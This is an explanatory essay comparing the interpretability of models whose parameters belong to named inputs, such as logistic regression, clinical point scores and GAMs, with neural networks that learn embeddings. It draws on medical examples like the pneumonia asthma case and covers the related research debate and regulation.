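# Are models whose parameters correspond to individual inputs easier to interpret than models that learn an encoding?

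## What it means for a parameter to belong to one input value

In machine learning, interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model gets from its inputs to its output. A model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set during training to fit past cases. In a logistic regression that predicts a medical complication, one parameter belongs to "has diabetes" and another to "is 75 or older". Other models, especially neural networks, first turn the inputs into vectors (lists of numbers) whose entries have no names, and compute the prediction from those.

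Many people think models whose parameters correspond to individual inputs are easier to interpret than models that learn an encoding, and that this matters most when someone has to answer for the decision. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of sixteen interpretable methods, gives accountability as a reason such methods are increasingly used in healthcare, finance and law. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), the computer scientist Zachary Lipton doubted the general claim, partly because "interpretability" has no agreed meaning. To judge the claim, we first need to know what it means for a parameter to belong to an input, because the numbers inside a learned vector can also belong to one.

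### One-hot coding and log-odds

Most of the debate concerns tabular data, in which each row is one case, such as a patient, and each column is one property of it. Some columns hold measurements such as blood pressure. Others hold categories, which have to be turned into numbers because a model can only do arithmetic. Guo and Berkhahn (2016) point out in *Entity Embeddings of Categorical Variables* that if red, blue and yellow become 1, 2 and 3, it doesn't follow that the average of red and yellow is blue. Simply numbering the categories is therefore risky, because a formula that multiplies the code by a weight has that assumption built in.

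One-hot coding avoids the problem by giving every category its own column and representing each case as a row of zeros with a single 1. In an example from Zhu, Qiu and Fu's *Comparative Study on the Performance of Categorical Variable Encoders* (2024), spring becomes [1, 0, 0, 0], summer [0, 1, 0, 0], and so on. One-hot coding also works for a measurement divided into bands, such as under 60, 60 to 74, and 75 or over. Each category or band (or each word, where the input is text) is then an input symbol, one distinct thing that the model can receive. But a column with many distinct values turns into very many columns, which requires more computation and raises the risk of overfitting (fitting accidents of the training data), according to the survey *Representation Learning for Tabular Data* (2025).

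Logistic regression attaches one number to each column and adds the numbers up. It cannot add probabilities directly, since the total could pass 100%. So it works with the odds, p/(1−p), where p is the probability of the outcome, and takes their logarithm. This quantity, the log-odds, can have any value, negative or positive. The model is

log(p/(1−p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₖxₖ

The x's are the inputs. The intercept, β₀, is the log-odds when all inputs are zero, and each other β is the coefficient of one column. The formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) converts a sum s back into a probability.

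Take an invented model with an intercept of −3.0, a coefficient of +0.7 for diabetes and one of +1.1 for age 75 or over. It distinguishes four kinds of patient:

| Patient | Sum (log-odds) | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −3.0 | 4.7% |
| Diabetes only | −3.0 + 0.7 = −2.3 | 9.1% |
| 75 or over only | −3.0 + 1.1 = −1.9 | 13% |
| Both | −3.0 + 0.7 + 1.1 = −1.2 | 23% |

Diabetes adds 0.7 to the sum whatever the patient's age, which doubles the odds, since e^0.7 is about 2.0. But it raises the risk by about 4 percentage points in a younger patient and about 10 in an older one. The parameter therefore has a fixed meaning only on the log-odds scale, and even in a model this small, a reader would be wrong to take "+0.7" as a fixed amount of extra risk.

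The 1.1 belongs to a band of age values. Age could instead enter the model as a number of years with a single coefficient, a slope, of perhaps 0.04. A 40-year-old would then get 1.6 and an 80-year-old 3.2. The slope belongs to a measurement and acts at every age, so each birthday adds 0.04. With the band, the 75th birthday adds 1.1 and the next twenty add nothing. Both numbers are input-tied parameters, meaning learned numbers that belong to one input symbol or one named measurement and take effect only through it. But the band's number can be read directly, while the slope has to be multiplied by the patient's age and relies on the assumption that age has a linear effect.

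Banding is common in commercial models. Lipton reports that Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO credit score, trains its credit models with logistic regression and cites interpretability as a reason. The models' inputs include yes/no columns for bands of average account age and debt ratio.

### Point scores and shape functions

Doctors have long used models of this sort, called risk scores or point scores, without a computer. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016) defines a risk score as a linear model that lets people assess risk by "adding, subtracting, and multiplying a few small numbers". CHADS₂, which estimates the risk of stroke in patients with atrial fibrillation, gives one point each for chronic heart failure, hypertension, age 75 or over and diabetes, and two for a past stroke. An 80-year-old with diabetes and none of the other conditions has two points. Experts set some scores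 by judgment, and others come from scaling and rounding the coefficients of a logistic regression.

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *FasterRisk*, a method for learning such scores from data, write the general formula as

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₖxₖ)/m))

where the w's are whole numbers and m is a multiplier that converts points into log-odds. One of their scores estimates the risk that a breast lesion is malignant, for patients who have had a biopsy. It gives 4 points for an irregular shape, −5 for a circumscribed margin, 2 for a spiculated (spiky) one, 1 for age 45 or over and 3 for age 60 or over. The risks in their conversion table imply an m of about 3.1, so that a point is worth roughly 0.32 on the log-odds scale. A patient of 62 meets both age conditions and collects 4 points, which without any other item means a risk of 57.9%, against 34.6% for a patient of 50 and 27.8%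 for one under 45. The 3 is therefore the step that occurs at 60 and not the whole contribution of being over 60. Even on an index card, one has to know how the coding cuts up the measurement before a parameter can be read correctly.

Add enough steps and the age items begin to trace a curve. A generalized additive model (GAM) takes this as its starting point and learns one curve per input. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, give the form

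g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_D(x_D)

E[y] is the expected outcome, which for a yes/no outcome is the probability of a yes. The link function g converts it to the scale on which the terms add up, usually the log-odds for yes/no outcomes. Each f is a shape function, a curve or set of steps that the model learns for one input and that anyone can plot. Inputs don't interact unless the modeller includes a term for the pair. Logistic regression is the special case in which every shape function is a straight line, as Singh and Gao (2022) note in *Emb-GAM*. Cutting all the measurements into yes/no columns turns a linear model into a GAM, and Liu and colleagues use this to make their scores more flexible.

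The shape functions of the Explainable Boosting Machine, a widely used GAM from Microsoft, can be close to lists of parameters. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), who introduced the model in *InterpretML*, write that each function acts as a lookup table. The model looks up the patient's value for each input in that input's table and adds up the contributions it finds. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025) describes each table entry as a key, which is a range of the measurement, and a value, which is the learned score for that range, so changing the model by hand only requires overwriting a score.

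*Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026) gives a made-up example with two inputs, x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 0.5. The table for x₁ returns −0.36, the table for x₂ returns 0.13, and a third table for the two inputs jointly returns 0.25. With an intercept of zero, the sum is 0.02, which corresponds to a probability of 50.5%. Every number in this calculation can be inspected, but the 0.25 belongs to the pair of values, not to either input alone.

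A GAM's shape functions can be smooth splines or small neural networks instead of steps, as Zhang and colleagues explain. The curve for age may then depend on hundreds of weights, none of which a person could interpret alone, but all of them still act only through age. A doctor can read the height of the curve at 78, even if the model doesn't store that number and has to compute it. So the useful question about any model is whether an input value has its own contribution, either stored as a parameter or computed from many.

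### Learned encodings and the freedom to rotate

A learned encoding is a vector, found in training, that represents an input or a whole patient and whose coordinates have no preassigned meaning. The simplest way to make one is with an embedding table, which has one row per symbol and as many columns as the designer chooses. To process a symbol, the network looks up its row. Guo and Berkhahn applied this method, already familiar from work on language, to tabular data and used it to take third place in a public competition to predict daily sales for a German drugstore chain. Their demonstration model gave each of 1,115 stores a row of 10 numbers and each day of the week a row of six. They also showed that looking up a row is the same operation as multiplying a one-hot vector by the table. *Representation Learning for Tabular Data* describes a scheme for measurements, in which the network multiplies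 a learned vector by the measurement and adds a constant vector, so the measurement has a slope for each coordinate instead of a single slope.

Embeddings are attractive because the model can apply what it learns about one input value to similar values. One-hot coding treats every store as unrelated to every other, whereas training an embedding tends to place stores with similar sales patterns close together, which helps when there is little data on each store.

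An embedding table also has parameters that belong to one input value. The row for store 17 is used only when the input is store 17, so it belongs to that store as much as a logistic regression's coefficient for store 17 would. The two models differ in whether a single number, such as one coordinate of the row, means anything on its own.

Let E be the table and W the weights of the linear step that follows, so that the rest of the network receives only the product EW. For any invertible matrix R, such as a rotation, replacing E with ER and W with R⁻¹W leaves this product unchanged, because ER·R⁻¹W = EW. The predictions therefore stay the same for every input.

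Suppose two symbols, A and B, have the rows E_A = (1, 0) and E_B = (0, 1), and the output weights are u = (0.5, −0.2). Symbol A contributes 1 × 0.5 + 0 × (−0.2) = 0.5, and symbol B contributes −0.2. Here the first coordinate corresponds to A and the second to B. Rotating the rows and weights by 45° gives E_A = (0.71, −0.71), E_B = (0.71, 0.71) and u = (0.21, −0.49). A's contribution is now 0.71 × 0.21 + 0.71 × 0.49, which is still 0.5, and B's is still −0.2. But the two symbols now have the same first coordinate and opposite second ones, so neither coordinate corresponds to a single symbol. The two versions give identical predictions on all possible data, so data on outcomes can't be used to choose between them.

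*Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints* (Papageorgiou, 2026) proves the general result for embedding tables on categorical data and concludes that nobody should interpret particular coordinate values. Common forms of regularisation, the penalties that keep weights small during training, don't determine the coordinates either when they depend only on the vectors' squared lengths, because a rotation preserves lengths. *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (Carrington, Bharath and Preston, 2019) shows the same freedom in word2vec and GloVe, two standard ways of turning words into vectors.

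The freedom also has some effect in practice. *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017), a study of Russian word vectors, reports that retraining a model generally yields nearly the same embedding, but rotated.

Rotation preserves the distances and angles between rows, so "store 17 lies close to store 40" remains true in every rotated version. It may not remain true under other invertible changes, which stretch some directions more than others. Carrington and colleagues point out that these changes give equally good solutions for the word models they examine. An analyst can also look for a rotation whose axes carry meaning. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) describes one such method, which seeks axes on which only a few words score highly, and notes that the rotation loses no information. A person then interprets the axes and names them.

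Logistic regression on one-hot inputs has no such choice of axes, because the coding fixes the columns before training. A rotation that mixed the diabetes and age columns would produce two new columns, neither of which would correspond to a named input.

### Where the tie between input and effect breaks

Rotation freedom does not by itself make a model opaque. Suppose that the network does nothing with its embeddings except multiply each by a weight vector and add up the results:

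s = β₀ + w₁·u₁(c₁) + w₂·u₂(c₂) + … + wₘ·uₘ(cₘ)

where uⱼ(cⱼ) is the row for the category cⱼ that the patient has in column j. Each product wⱼ·uⱼ(cⱼ) is a single number that depends on one category alone. Someone can compute it once for every category, store the results and throw the embeddings away. What remains is a logistic regression. Zhu and colleagues prove the general statement: for any way of encoding a category as a vector, followed by any linear map, some linear map on the one-hot code gives the same result. Papageorgiou's own predictor has this additive form, so in that one model the embedding coordinates have no meaning while the contribution of every category can be read off exactly.

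Singh and Gao built a text classifier on this principle. A large language model turns each word or short phrase in a sentence into a vector, and a linear model with weights w acts on the sum of the vectors. After training, each word or phrase x has a single coefficient, w·φ(x), where φ(x) is its vector. Classifying a sentence then only requires looking up the coefficients and adding them, without running the language model, which has about 110 million parameters. "Not good" can have a coefficient different from the sum of those for "not" and "good", because the classifier treats the phrase as a separate symbol.

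The two models are equivalent in what they can express, but they may learn different things from limited data, since a one-hot model has to estimate each category's number separately. In a simulation by Zhu and colleagues, a linear regression predicted a quantity that rose by one from each season to the next, plus noise. With five cases per season, the one-hot version did worse than a version given the true season values as input, and the gap closed as the number of cases per season grew towards 100.

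When later layers mix the inputs before the final sum, a parameter that belongs to one input value no longer gives that value's contribution to the output. Suppose a hidden unit adds 0.7 for diabetes and 1.1 for age 75 or over, subtracts 1.0, and passes on the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. (This rule, known as ReLU, is among the most common in neural networks.) A patient with diabetes alone reaches −0.3, so the unit passes on 0. Age alone gives 0.1, and both together give 0.8. The 0.7 still applies only to the diabetes input, but diabetes adds nothing in a younger patient and 0.7 in an older one, so no single number for diabetes would be correct. With hundreds of units and several layers, the contribution of diabetes depends on everything else in the record. Guo and Berkhahn wanted their network's deeper layers to "form complex combinations" of the inputs, and these combinations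 are a source of its power.

ReLU also limits the argument from rotation. It acts on each coordinate separately, so it gives different results after a rotation. The axes can therefore be chosen freely for an embedding table and the linear step after it, but not for every vector inside a network.

In an input-tied model, each symbol has a contribution on a known scale, and the contributions are added together, with any exceptions written as separate terms. In a network built on learned encodings, the coordinates have no fixed meaning, and the layers above them make a symbol's effect depend on the other symbols present. This dependence makes the network harder to interpret than the lack of fixed meaning does, because without it one could always compute each symbol's contribution from its encoding. A symbol can have its own parameters without addition (some models give each symbol a whole matrix),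 but addition lets a person read one contribution without knowing the rest.

### Which sense of transparency is at stake

Lipton separates two things people want from an interpretable model. Transparency is an understanding of how the model works. A post-hoc explanation is an account of the model's output that a separate method produces after training, such as a heat map over an X-ray, a list of similar past patients, or a small linear model fitted around a single prediction to imitate a larger model. Billa and colleagues object that these explanations are approximations and may misstate how the model reached its result. In a GAM, the sum that produces the prediction is also the explanation, so the explanation always matches the calculation. Sankaran (2024), in *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI*, uses the term "glass box" for models designed to be easy to describe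 accurately and to alter. Another common term is "white-box model", which means a model whose whole calculation a person can inspect in terms of its named inputs.

Lipton distinguishes three senses of transparency. Simulatability means that a person can work through the entire calculation from the inputs and parameters in reasonable time. Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for example whether one can prove that it will reach a unique solution.

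The claim that input-tied parameters make a model easier to interpret is about decomposability. Billa and colleagues classify logistic regression and the Explainable Boosting Machine as decomposable, and reserve simulatability for small decision trees and short formulas. CHADS₂ has both properties, since a doctor can do the whole sum mentally. A logistic regression with 5,000 diagnosis codes is decomposable but not simulatable, because a reader can look up the coefficient for any one code but can't hold the whole model in mind. Lipton argues that a sufficiently large linear model may be less transparent than a compact neural network, which is a fair point about simulatability but doesn't make the linear model less decomposable.

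His other objection is relevant here. Decomposability requires intelligible inputs, and linear models often match the accuracy of deep networks only after someone has heavily engineered their inputs. A doctor can interpret a coefficient of 0.7 on "diabetes" because that input has a clear meaning. The same coefficient on a weighted blend of forty laboratory values belongs just as strictly to one input, but a doctor could do very little with it.

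## The case for input-tied parameters in clinical decisions

Doctors already understand most entries in a hospital record, such as age, temperature or a history of asthma. If a model ties a parameter to one of these entries, a doctor can compare that parameter with medical knowledge. The best-known argument for using such models in medicine comes from a project in which this kind of comparison revealed a dangerous pattern.

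### The pneumonia study

In the mid-1990s, a large US project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain why the project rejected its most accurate models, then analyse some of the same data with newer methods.

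The most accurate models were neural networks, which reached an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) But another method in the project learned if-then rules, and it produced a rule that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

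The rule matched the data. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide who could go home would have withheld the treatment that had lowered asthmatic patients' death rate.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the pattern too. They knew several ways to fix this, such as deleting the asthma input or retraining without asthmatic patients, but they had no good way to find out what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might recommend sending them home. So the project went ahead with logistic regression. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but changing one weight would correct it.

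The rules and the logistic regression both contained the asthma effect, while the researchers only inferred that the networks did. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless retells the story as a black-box model's mistake. Input-tied parameters let people notice the pattern but didn't stop a model from learning it.

For the newer analysis, Caruana and colleagues used the records of 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) died. The 46 inputs came from medical histories, physical examinations, laboratory tests and chest X-rays. The researchers trained their models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. Their preferred model was a GAM with 56 terms, one for each input and one for each of 10 pairs of inputs, out of 1,035 possible pairs. They compared it with a plain GAM, logistic regression and two methods that combine many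 decision trees.

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 |
| GAM | 0.8542 |
| GAM with pair terms | 0.8576 |

The readable models were at least as accurate as the two black boxes, but the differences were small. The comparison also didn't include a neural network, and in the 1990s neural networks had beaten logistic regression on these data by about 0.02 AUC. Some of the GAM's advantage came from its curves. The logistic regression used ranges defined by medical experts, such as age bands, and when the researchers gave the GAM the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

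The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) estimates the effect in these records as a 20% reduction in the odds of death. For a patient at the average risk of 10.9%, this lowers the predicted risk to 8.9%.

Caruana and colleagues describe two ways to edit the term. An expert can delete it, which returns this patient to 10.9%, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Deletion doesn't shift the model's overall level of risk, because they centre every term to average zero over the training patients. But it probably leaves this patient's estimate too low, since the researchers believe that asthmatic patients are at much higher risk if they stay out of hospital. The data contain few such patients, so an expert who redraws the term has to use information from outside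 the data to decide how much asthma should raise the risk.

Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, perhaps for the same reason as asthma. The curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120, and no patient had a recorded value in that range. Hospitals had apparently entered normal heart rates as zero, the same code they used for a missing measurement.

### How much the readers had to know already

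A fair objection is that doctors could recognise the error from the parameter only because they already knew that asthma is dangerous for someone with pneumonia. If the same negative number had belonged to an obscure blood marker, they might have taken it for a discovery. Grote (2023) observes in *The Allure of Simplicity* that medical knowledge is incomplete, so it can be hard to judge whether a relationship in a model is causal or spurious. A doctor with a mistaken theory might even "correct" a term that was right.

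The reply is that medical knowledge is of little use in checking a model unless doctors have something to apply it to. The doctors knew just as much about asthma when they considered the neural networks. They could have fed a network pairs of patients who differed only in asthma, but first they would have had to think of testing for its effect. Doctors reading a list of 56 terms can also find questions that nobody thought to ask, such as why the heart-rate curve is flat.

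Lengerich and colleagues have automated part of the search. Their program replaces each jump in a shape function with a straight slope and measures how much worse the curve then fits the patients' outcomes. If the fit is much worse, the jump is probably real and may mark a threshold at which doctors change the treatment. The program also looks for curves that rise and then fall. Such a hump suggests that the sickest patients are getting better care than the moderately sick. A U-shaped curve is usually harmless, since many measurements have a healthy middle range.

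They found such a hump in recent intensive-care records. The risk of death was highest for patients with moderately raised creatinine, a sign of poor kidney function, and lower for those with severely raised levels. Doctors were also much more likely to use machines that take over the kidneys' work for patients with high levels. A program can detect this kind of hump without any information about kidneys, if it is reasonable to assume that untreated risk changes smoothly and doesn't fall as an illness gets worse. It could not have found the asthma problem, because asthma was a yes/no input and so has no curve.

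### What a doctor can do with visible terms

The simplest use of input-tied parameters is to recompute a score. In the invented model of diabetes and age described earlier, an 80-year-old whose record wrongly lists diabetes gets a risk of 23% instead of 13%, and the doctor or the patient can correct this with a calculator. Someone with a black box could also correct the entry and rerun the model, but they would first have to suspect that the entry mattered, whereas the additive model shows what each entry contributed.

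A doctor can also see what a model leaves out. Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) gives an example from the courts. US judges use a proprietary score, COMPAS, to assess whether a defendant will be arrested again. The score doesn't account for the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. If the formula were public, they could see that they had to weigh the crime separately. Similarly, a doctor who sees that a score has no term for frailty can allow for it, and the sizes of the other terms give some idea of how large an allowance would change the decision.

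This becomes harder in large models. Caruana and colleagues also trained a GAM on 195,901 hospital patients to predict who would return within 30 days. It had 4,456 terms, too many to read through, so they sorted the terms by how much each one added to a particular patient's risk. For a patient with a predicted risk of 93%, the largest contributions were:

| Entry in the record | Added to the log-odds |
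|---|---|
| 40 inpatient visits ever | 0.31 |
| 19 inpatient visits in the last 12 months | 0.30 |
| 10 in the last 6 months | 0.28 |
| 4 in the last 3 months | 0.21 |
| Amoxicillin, an antibiotic | 0.20 |
| Verapamil, a heart and blood-pressure drug | 0.19 |

A doctor could check all six terms against the record in a few minutes. A recent hospital stay counts in four of them, so a stay entered by mistake would distort all four. But the six terms add only about 1.5 to the log-odds, and raising the predicted risk from the average readmission rate of 8.9% to this patient's 93% takes about 5. More than two-thirds of the patient's extra risk came from terms further down the list. The doctor can contest any individual term, but the short list is a summary that leaves out most of the calculation.

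### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

With today's methods, the pneumonia researchers might have kept their neural networks and added post-hoc explanations. Rudin argues against doing this for any high-stakes decision. She defines an explanation as a second, simpler model that reproduces most of a black box's outputs. If it reproduced all of them, it could replace the black box as an interpretable model. So if the black box is still needed, the explanation must differ from it somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who can't tell which cases are wrong has little reason to trust it in any given case.

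The user can sometimes tell that an imitation differs from the original model by running both on a patient and comparing the outputs. The harder problem is that two models can reach the same output from different inputs. In Rudin's example, the news organisation ProPublica built a linear model to imitate COMPAS, found that the imitation depended on race, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model can imitate COMPAS well by using race even if COMPAS does not use it. Rudin would call such imitations summaries of a model's predictions, not explanations.

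Other explanations are accurate but leave out too much. A heat map over a photograph shows which parts of the image influenced a network, but not how. Rudin shows two nearly identical maps for the same picture of a dog, one explaining why it might be a husky and the other why it might be a flute.

Her argument also depends on an interpretable model being about as accurate. She believes this is usually true when the data are structured and the inputs are meaningful, and writes that she has not yet found a high-stakes application that needs a complete black box. She therefore suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would only require developers of black boxes to report how well interpretable methods perform on the same task.

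Rudin also counts short lists of if-then rules and models that compare a new case with past ones as interpretable, so her argument isn't specific to input-tied parameters. She favours models with few terms because people can keep only a handful of things in mind at once. A GAM with 4,456 terms meets her demand that a model be its own explanation, but it has far more terms than the short scores she recommends.

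*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that an approximate explanation can still help doctors understand roughly how a system behaves, improve the joint accuracy of doctor and system, and help doctors justify their decisions. Rudin shows that such an explanation must sometimes be wrong, but that doesn't rule out these benefits. Experiments are needed to find out whether doctors are better off with an approximate explanation than with none.

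### Which questions a computer can answer exactly

Some explanations avoid Rudin's dilemma because they are exactly true but describe too little of the model to replace it. An example is "This patient's heart failure and kidney disease are enough for a high-risk result, whatever else is in the record." The difficulty is finding such statements, which mathematical results show is easier for linear models.

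*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares three types of model that take yes/no inputs and give a yes/no answer. For each type, it analyses how the computation needed to answer a question about a prediction grows with model size. One type, the linear classifier, answers yes when a weighted sum of the inputs reaches a threshold, as a logistic regression does once someone sets a cut-off for "high risk".

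| Question | Linear classifier | Decision tree | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest number of inputs that would have to change to reverse the result? | Quick | Quick | NP-complete |
| Are these particular inputs enough to guarantee the result? | Quick | Quick | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that guarantees it? | Quick | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
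| If we fix some inputs, how many ways of filling in the rest give a yes? | #P-complete | Quick | #P-complete |

"Quick" means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The other labels refer to classes of problems with no known method that is quick in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. They also believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones.

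The linear classifier does well because we only have to sort the contributions by size to find the smallest change that reverses a result and the smallest set of inputs that guarantees it. In an invented point score, heart failure gives 4 points, kidney disease 3, diabetes 2 and smoking 1, and anyone with 5 or more points is classed as high risk. A patient who smokes and has heart failure and kidney disease has 8 points. Removing heart failure, the largest contribution, leaves 4 points, so one change is enough to reverse the result. Heart failure alone doesn't guarantee the result, but heart failure and kidney disease together give 7 points, which is enough whatever the other entries are.

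Sorting doesn't work for a multilayer network, because the effect of one input depends on the others. In the worst case there may be no method much better than trying combinations, and 46 yes/no inputs have about 70 trillion of them.

Decision trees are harder to interpret than their reputation as the most readable models suggests. Anyone can follow a tree from the top to a result, and the conditions on that path guarantee the result. But the path may include unnecessary conditions, and finding the smallest set that still guarantees the result is NP-complete even for a single tree.

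Of the four questions, the hardest to answer for a linear classifier is how many possible patients would get a yes. This requires counting all the combinations of weights that reach the threshold, which is hard in general. Barceló and colleagues show that the counting becomes manageable when the weights are small whole numbers, and that a computer can closely approximate the count whatever the weights. Neither is true of multilayer networks. A clinical point score has small whole-number weights, so it does well on all four questions.

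These advantages don't extend to every GAM. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, find that the first three questions are quick to answer for any GAM whose inputs each take values from a short fixed list. With continuous inputs, they are still quick to answer if the curves are splines, but hard if the curves are neural networks or combinations of many trees, as in the Explainable Boosting Machine. The computer has to find the highest and lowest points of each curve, which is easy when it can go through a list of values. Dividing measurements into a few bands makes the questions quick to answer again, but loses some detail.

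Barceló and colleagues don't claim to have found the right definition of interpretability. Their results are about the worst case, so a particular network may be much easier to analyse. The results are also about what a computer can work out, which isn't the same as what a person understands.

### Whether good test results are enough

The ethicist Alex John London doubts that doctors need interpretable models. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he argues that medicine has always relied on treatments that work for unknown reasons. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew its mechanism, and researchers still can't fully explain why lithium stabilises mood. Other treatments rested on plausible causal theories that turned out to be wrong. London concludes that careful evidence that a treatment works is more reliable than a theory of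 why it works, and that we should judge medical AI by the same standard, preferably in randomised trials. *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, an article that opposes black boxes in medicine, calls this the best objection to its position.

London's view also casts doubt on editing models, because a doctor who redraws a term is relying on a causal theory, and such theories have often been wrong. But the asthma case shows that the type of test matters. The model with the asthma term had the best AUC in the comparison because the test patients had received the same intensive care as the training patients. No test on records like these would have revealed the danger. Reading the term revealed it without putting anyone at risk. A trial in which the model decided who went home might also have revealed it, but only after some asthmatic patients had gone without the care they needed.

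Grote agrees with London that patient outcomes ultimately matter most, but he doubts that we can learn as much from a trial of a model as from a trial of a drug. A drug's effects often carry over from the trial to ordinary practice, while a model may fail in another hospital in the same city if that hospital labels its data differently or has different cameras. Grote mentions a system for detecting eye disease that outperformed specialists during development but could not grade many of the images taken in a poorly lit hospital in Thailand. He also worries that doctors who can't examine the reasons for a model's output will defer to it, and that good average performance doesn't show that a model is right about a particular patient.

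Any statistical model, including a readable one, can fail when conditions change, but a readable model gives people a better chance of predicting the failure. A hospital that records normal heart rates as their actual values instead of zero could look at the pneumonia model, with its heart-rate curve, and see that it wouldn't suit the hospital's data.

Another reply to London, *“Just” Accuracy?*, argues that when AI helps decide who receives scarce medical resources, fair procedure requires explainability even if the system is accurate.

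Grote defends interpretable models on the condition that interpretability helps people check that a model will work outside its training data and helps doctors make good decisions with it. He calls interpretability strong when the whole model is simple, like a regression or a decision tree, and moderate when a deep network contains some interpretable parts. He thinks strong interpretability often isn't feasible, since a regression is unlikely to replace a deep network that reads scans extremely well.

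Grote's example of the moderate version is a network that assesses breast lesions by comparing parts of a mammogram with typical cases it has learned. Its AUC was about 7 points below the radiologists' 0.91 in the same study. Before calling this approach superior, Grote wants to know how its accuracy compares with an unrestricted network's, whether developers gain more control, and whether doctors make fewer mistakes with it than with post-hoc explanations. He also asks whether it can work for diseases that medicine understands less well. So Grote supports interpretability by design, but for medical images he doesn't expect it to come from input-tied parameters. A single pixel has no medical meaning, so a doctor would learn nothing from its coefficient.

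### What the law requires

Neither the EU nor the US has adopted a rule like Rudin's. She had earlier criticised the EU's data protection law for leaving it unclear whether explanations had to be accurate or faithful to the model. The EU AI Act of 2024 goes further for high-risk systems, which include AI in medical devices that need approval from an outside body. Developers must design these systems so that users can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Padmanabhan and colleagues summarise the Act's transparency rules as a duty to disclose a system's use, purpose and limitations. None of these rules requires a white-box model, and a developer may try to comply with a neural network, clear instructions and post-hoc explanations. The Act as adopted applies these requirements to medical devices from August 2, 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them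 until August 2028 at the latest.

Under a US law of December 2016, some software that supports doctors' decisions is exempt from regulation as a medical device. The FDA, which regulates drugs and medical devices, published its current guidance on the exemption on January 6, 2026, and reissued it on January 29. One of the criteria comes close to requiring interpretability. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the software must allow health professionals to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software when they diagnose or treat a patient.

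A point score meets this criterion easily if it displays its points. But the guidance doesn't require visible parameters. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that developers state the intended use, the patient population and the required inputs, and describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm. Developers could provide all of this for a neural network. The previous guidance, from 2022, seemed to require so much disclosure that FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* calls it virtually impossible to satisfy, partly because companies wanted to protect proprietary information.

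The National Law Review reports that the FDA will now also consider how urgent the decision is and how much of it the software automates, since a doctor with no time to review a recommendation can't do so independently. This could count against even a simple score in an emergency. Software that fails the criterion is still legal if its maker follows the FDA's rules for medical devices, which don't require a white-box model either.

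## The case for learned encodings that are translated back into named inputs

A model that adds one contribution per input can use a combination of inputs only if it has a term for that combination. Many diseases show up as combinations of measurements. In *From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules*, Lotfian Delouee, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) point out that clinicians read several indicators together, each incomplete by itself. They argue that a learned encoding can also combine indicators, because the network processes all the measurements jointly to produce it.

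Proponents of learned encodings compare a coordinate of an encoding to serum creatinine, which doctors use as a sign of kidney function although it doesn't measure filtration directly. But a coordinate, unlike creatinine, has no known meaning, so several groups have tried to translate encodings back into named inputs. A perfect translation would let a hospital use a network that captures combinations of inputs and still understand its result. How close these groups come depends on what information the translation loses.

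### Naming the features in a hidden layer

Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTAB*, start by training an ordinary neural network. Its last hidden layer is a learned encoding, h, which has 32 numbers for one of their datasets. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites h as a longer list of features, a, while a penalty keeps the features' activity low:

a = ReLU(Mh + b), ĥ = Mᵀa

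Here M is a matrix, b is a list of constants and ĥ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of h. In the third step, they freeze both networks and retrain only the output weights, W, to predict from ĥ instead of h. Finally, they multiply W by Mᵀ, which gives one weight per feature for each possible outcome. The score is a weighted sum of 64 features, much as in a logistic regression. On this dataset, the resulting model is only slightly less accurate than the original network.

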